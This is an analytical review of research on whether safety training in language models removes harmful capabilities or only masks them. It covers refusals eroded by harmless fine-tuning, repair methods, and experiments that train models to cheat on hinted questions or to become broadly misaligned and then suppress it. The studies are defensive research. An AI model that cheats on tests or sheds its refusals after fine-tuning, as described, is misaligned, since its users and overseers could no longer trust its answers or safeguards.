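Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests that it may be able to answer. The refusal suppresses that ability, like the wrapper in Jain and colleagues' small models. The refusal's value depends on whether it survives later fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose, and it often doesn't, even when the new data are harmless.

### What a lost refusal shows

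Suppose a chat model refuses to help with hacking, and a company then fine-tunes it on 15,000 everyday instructions and answers. If the model now gives competent hacking advice, it can't have learned it from the new data. The knowledge must have stayed in the weights, so safety training had only masked it.

That reasoning fails if the later data could have taught the capability from scratch. Everyday instructions contain little about hacking, but they teach a model to answer questions fully and directly. Even a model that had never learned to refuse might therefore get better at answering harmful questions. The problem is worse when a habit returns, such as cheating on tests, because a model can pick up habits quickly. The right control is again a model that never had the knowledge or habit and receives the same later training, like O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models for biology.

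Refusal is a capability too, so fine-tuning on harmless data might destroy the mechanism behind it or only override it. A relearning test for refusals can help show which happened.

### Training settings in harmless fine-tuning

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argued that poorly chosen training settings cause much of the damage to refusals. They fine-tuned chat models on three harmless collections of instructions and answers: Dolly (about 15,000 examples), Alpaca (about 50,000) and samples of similar sizes from ORCA. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and the number of batches used for each update, but always used the AdamW optimizer.

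The team then gave each model 520 harmful requests and counted a response as unsafe if it contained no stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on Dolly with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 8, gave unsafe responses to 16.0% of the requests. The best settings cut this to 4.6% and raised the model's score for following instructions from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, better settings cut unsafe responses from 18.5% to 8.1% but lowered the instruction score from 4.98 to 4.67. Fine-tuning on ORCA led to almost no unsafe responses, so the choice of data mattered too.

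Lower learning rates and larger batches reduced unsafe responses. To check that the low-rate models had not simply learned less, the researchers trained them for longer. In one case, the longer training reduced unsafe responses from 15.6% to 8.6%.

They also tested other models and harder requests. The table shows results after fine-tuning on Dolly. The first two numeric columns give the percentage of unsafe responses (lower is better), and the last gives a score on harmless requests (higher is better).

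| Model and training | Direct harmful requests | Disguised harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary settings | 16.0 | 57.5 | 80.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, best settings | 4.6 | 48.9 | 74.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, weight averaging | 2.5 | 37.3 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary settings | 63.5 | 83.1 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, best settings | 13.3 | 66.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, weight averaging | 3.1 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
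| Phi-3 3B, ordinary settings | 49.0 | 80.0 | 82.9 |
| Phi-3 3B, best settings | 18.3 | 65.7 | 77.6 |
| Phi-3 3B, weight averaging | 1.5 | 49.4 | 78.6 |

Better settings greatly reduced unsafe responses to direct requests in all three models, but lowered their scores on harmless requests by 5 to 9 points, so some of the reduction may come from a general reluctance to answer. The models still gave unsafe responses to disguised requests about half the time or more.

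Kim and colleagues attribute the lost refusals to how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Models whose weights had moved further gave more unsafe responses. Adding random noise to the weights had a similar effect, and at one noise level refusals had disappeared while the ability to follow instructions had declined only slowly. The noise result is better evidence of masking than the fine-tuning results because random noise, like quantization, can't add knowledge of how to do anything harmful. But it is evidence of masking only if the unsafe responses are competent answers, and a search for refusal phrases can't establish that.

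### Averaging the weights

The weight averaging in the table is a moving average that the researchers update at every step:

θ̄ₜ = η θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − η) θₜ

Here θₜ is the vector of current weights, θ̄ₜ is the average, and η (not the learning rate) is the fraction of the old average that carries over. Adam's momentum averages gradients, but this method averages the weights themselves, which should keep the model closer to where it started.

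Averaging cut unsafe responses, as measured by a search for refusal phrases, to 2.7% after training on Dolly and 3.1% after training on Alpaca. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the instruction score was slightly lower on Dolly and higher on Alpaca.

But the formula can't explain these gains. One table lists the 2.7% result with an η of 0.25, although the text gives 0.1. With 0.25, the original weights make up only about a millionth of the average after ten steps, and the average trails the current weights by about a third of a step, so the averaged and current models should behave almost identically. Even an η of 0.01, where the average trails by a hundredth of a step, reportedly cut unsafe responses from 16.0% to 10.2%. The researchers' code may have done something stronger, such as repeatedly mixing in the original weights. In a separate test, merging the fine-tuned weights half and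 half with the original ones also made the model safer. The experiments therefore support staying close to the original weights better than they support this averaging rule.

LoRA fits the same explanation. In Llama 2 7B, it reduced unsafe responses to direct requests to 3.7%, but it scored 73.3 on harmless requests, compared with 80.5 for full fine-tuning.

### How the evaluator changes the result

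Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Improving the training settings on Dolly lowered the average score from 1.59 to 1.34. The average's excess over the minimum of 1 fell by 43%, while the number of responses without a refusal phrase fell by 71%. Some of the better model's responses that contained a refusal phrase must have scored above 1, because even if all those without one had scored 5, they would have added only 0.18 to the average, not 0.34.

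A broader study suggests that fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's measured rate of harmful responses depending on the benchmark. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. They tested each with 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful responses much less often than the original model on one benchmark and more often on another.

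The two evaluators also disagreed. One judged whether a response was harmful, and the other judged whether the model had complied with the request. During training on Alpaca, a one-billion-parameter Llama gave fewer harmful responses but complied more often. A model can comply safely, for instance by giving general information and a warning, so the disagreement doesn't mean that either measure is wrong.

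The most misleading scores came from models trained to answer multiple-choice questions. These models often answered safety questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. One version of Qwen3 4B was scored as giving harmful responses 48.7% of the time, up from 27.0% before fine-tuning. A search for refusal phrases would also count single-letter answers as unsafe. A model that answers this way has stopped refusing, but it hasn't shown that it can do what the request asked, so its score is not evidence for or against masking.

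Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the data and then improved. Comparing two optimizers at a single point in training could therefore reflect a difference in how quickly safety falls and recovers under each.

### Learning rates in chained tuning

In an earlier study, *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, on two tasks in turn. One task was for safety and the other for a general ability, such as answering science questions, and the study varied the learning rate for both. The safety tasks were recognizing toxic statements, answering questions designed to expose social bias, and responding gracefully to criticism of an offensive remark.

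In all nine pairs of tasks, training on the safety task first and the general task second reduced performance on the first task more than the opposite order did. When a model was trained on bias questions and then on science questions, its accuracy on the bias questions fell from 98% to 55%. In the opposite order, accuracy on the science questions fell by only one point.

A higher learning rate on the second task caused more forgetting of the first, as in other work on continual learning. A higher rate during the first task, safety training, led to less forgetting of the bias and criticism tasks but more forgetting of toxicity recognition. The researchers suspect that training on toxicity had not finished at the lowest rate, so the model had little to forget.

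They attribute the benefit of a higher learning rate on the first task to sharpness. Using the bound from Mirzadeh and colleagues, they measured sharpness as the largest curvature of the loss after each first task. It was markedly higher for two of the three safety tasks than for the general ones, and across the six tasks, higher curvature went with more forgetting. Six tasks are too few to separate the effect of curvature from that of other differences, such as answer format.

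Retraining on only 5% of the safety data, about 113 examples, restored almost all the accuracy the models had lost, as did five training steps drawing on the full dataset. This suggests that training on the general task had mostly masked the safety skill rather than removed it. Training the base model on the same 113 examples would be a useful control, because short answers in a fixed format might be easy to learn even for a model that had never had the skill.

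These tasks also differ from refusal, because a model that can label a statement as toxic might still write a toxic statement on request. The study did not test whether safety training had hidden a harmful capability.

### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning only overrides refusals, a small, well-aimed change to the weights might restore them. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that the refusal mechanism survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on Dolly and measured the loss on 330 harmful instructions before and after. The losses before and after correlated at about 0.99 with LoRA and between 0.85 and 0.99 with full fine-tuning. For harmless texts, the correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. The team also examined the curvature of one model's loss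 by shifting its weights in two directions. Fine-tuning had changed the curvature pattern far less for harmful content than for harmless text.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights rather than erasing it. The correlations only weakly support this. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of harmful responses rose from 1.4% to 25.5% after LoRA fine-tuning, while the correlation stayed at 0.995. The high correlation means that the harmful texts that were easy or hard for the model to predict before fine-tuning remained so afterwards. Since it barely changed when the model refused less often, it can't show much about what happened to the mechanism behind refusals.

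Their repair raises the loss on harmful examples (the forget set) while limiting the rise on harmless ones (the retain set). The direction of the update is

Δθ = H_r⁻¹ ∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set and H_r is the Hessian of the retain loss. Multiplying by the inverse of H_r shrinks the update in directions where the retain loss curves sharply. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) and the retain loss has a curvature of 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The update is then (0.01, 1), which raises the forget loss by about 1.01 and the retain loss by about 0.5. A plain gradient step with the same effect on the forget loss would be (0.505, 0.505), and it would raise the retain loss by about 12.9. The full Hessian of a large model would be far too big to compute, so the team works only with the LoRA weights and approximates the inverse.

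The table gives the percentage of harmful responses to 382 test requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA fine-tuning | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 25.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | 24.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 0.0 |

The repair raised the loss on Dolly by 0.1 to 0.2, so it undid a little of the new learning. It reduced harmful responses by only 57% to 75% after full fine-tuning. The restored refusals were also weaker than the original ones. Under an attack designed to get past shallow refusals, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers 63.0% of the time after the repair, compared with 78.4% without it and 47.4% before fine-tuning.

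The repair could have worked even if the old refusals were gone, because training against harmful examples could have built a new suppressor. The weaker resistance to attack is consistent with that. Applying the same update to a model that never had safety training would help show whether the repair recovered old refusals or built a new suppressor.

### Training away a misbehaviour

Refusal is hard to study in this way because nobody has an otherwise identical model that never learned the harmful material. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead taught models to misbehave, suppressed the misbehaviour and tried to bring it back with further training. For one of the two misbehaviours, they also gave this further training to the original model, which had never misbehaved.

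The first misbehaviour was cheating. The team trained two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, most of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The example answers mentioned the hint and followed it. The team counted a model as cheating when it answered a question correctly without a hint but switched to the wrong answer with one. The cheating rate in GPT-OSS rose from 26.1% to 70.3%.

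The second misbehaviour was much broader. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. An automatic judge rated 29.5% of its answers as misaligned.

The researchers then compared several ways of suppressing these behaviours. Supervised training used examples of good answers, and gradient ascent used examples of the bad behaviour. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each prompt and makes the better ones more probable. Their own method, PEARL, is a version of GRPO that sometimes starts the model partway through a misbehaving answer and rewards it for recovering. They designed it this way on the view that ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, much as unlearning did in Yoon and colleagues' experiments.

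The table gives the cheating rate of GPT-OSS in percent. The last two columns show the results of separate tests, one with 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples and the other with 2,000 examples of cheating.

| Method | After suppression | After reasoning data | After cheating data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 5.9 | 11.1 | 35.5 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 4.1 | 21.8 |

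Gradient ascent left the cheating rate at 44.7%. In Qwen it cut the rate to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly, so the training had removed more than the cheating. GRPO without prior supervised training also failed in Qwen, leaving the rate at 74.8%. PEARL was not always the most durable method, since after retraining on 2,000 cheating examples, Qwen cheated less if supervised training had suppressed the cheating.

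Cheating rose from 5.9% to 11.1% after training on harmless reasoning data. This looks like masking, but hints had already swayed the original GPT-OSS 26.1% of the time, so the model could be partly returning to its original suggestibility rather than to the cheating the team had taught it. Training the original model on the same data would help distinguish these explanations.

For the broad misbehaviour, the team did run the original model through the same insecure-code training. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

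| Model before retraining | No retraining | 2,000 code examples | 18,000 code examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| Suppressed by supervised training | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Suppressed by gradient ascent on the code | 4.3 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed by supervised training, then GRPO | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Suppressed by supervised training, then PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

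The rise from 3.8% to 14.8% came from the insecure code training teaching the misbehaviour afresh, not from a hidden behaviour resurfacing. The original model (first row) had no such behaviour to recover, yet it reached 26.5% on the same data. The suppressed models learned the misbehaviour more slowly than the original did. Training on harmless reasoning data didn't bring it back, and after supervised suppression, misaligned answers fell from 3.6% to 0.9% with that training.

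These results give no sign of masking, but they don't establish that the behaviour was removed. As in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, relearning can be slow because something hinders training rather than because the old behaviour is gone. The suppressed models had also been trained on 500 examples of safe answers, which the original model had not. Training the original model on those examples before the insecure code would show how much of the resistance came from safety training alone.

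The methods being compared also differed in other settings. For the cheating models, supervised training used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, reinforcement learning 5 × 10⁻⁵ and gradient ascent 5 × 10⁻⁶. Adam is the only optimizer the team lists. When the team varied the learning rate of the final retraining over a twentyfold range, PEARL generally remained the most resistant, except for cheating at the highest rate, where every method did badly.

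### The missing optimizer experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied the optimizer during safety training and then measured how quickly the suppressed behaviour returns under further fine-tuning, though several studies from 2026 come close.

The closest is Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*. They first train a model to be safe with ordinary gradients and then take a small number of zeroth-order steps, which use only loss values, as in Lang and colleagues' hybrid for unlearning. They measure fragility as the average rise in the safety loss f when random noise v shifts the weights:

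Rob(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ)

The constant ρ sets the amount of noise. The team proves that, under certain assumptions, one zeroth-order step from a point where the gradient of f is zero reduces this gap on average. The gap can also shrink because f(θ) itself gets worse, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee a safer model. The team reports that in practice the extra steps make safety more robust to noise and quantization rather than to further fine-tuning. Success against quantization doesn't necessarily carry over to relearning, as Lang and colleagues found with their sign-based optimizers.

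The evidence on sharpness-aware training has a similar gap. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies SAM to training on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, but perturbs only the 1% of neurons most closely tied to safety, because perturbing under 0.5% of the neurons already accounted for more than 80% of the worst-case rise in the loss. Safety improved on unfamiliar kinds of request and when some training labels were wrong, but neither test changes the weights after safety training.

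Other studies vary the training method or the data. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that supervised training, training on reasoning about safety, and preference training produced different internal mechanisms for refusal. None of the three produced refusals that were both spread across many components and responsive to small corrections without reducing the model's general ability.

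Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, studied durability directly, though with music and instruction data rather than safety data. Mixing some of the post-training data into pretraining barely changed how well the model did straight after post-training, but models with this early exposure forgot less when later fine-tuned on chemistry. Similarly, two optimizers could produce refusals that are equally reliable at first but differ greatly in reliability after a customer's fine-tuning. To test this, researchers could train copies of one pretrained model on the same safety data with different optimizers, match them on refusals and general ability, and then fine-tune each on harmless data at several learning rates.
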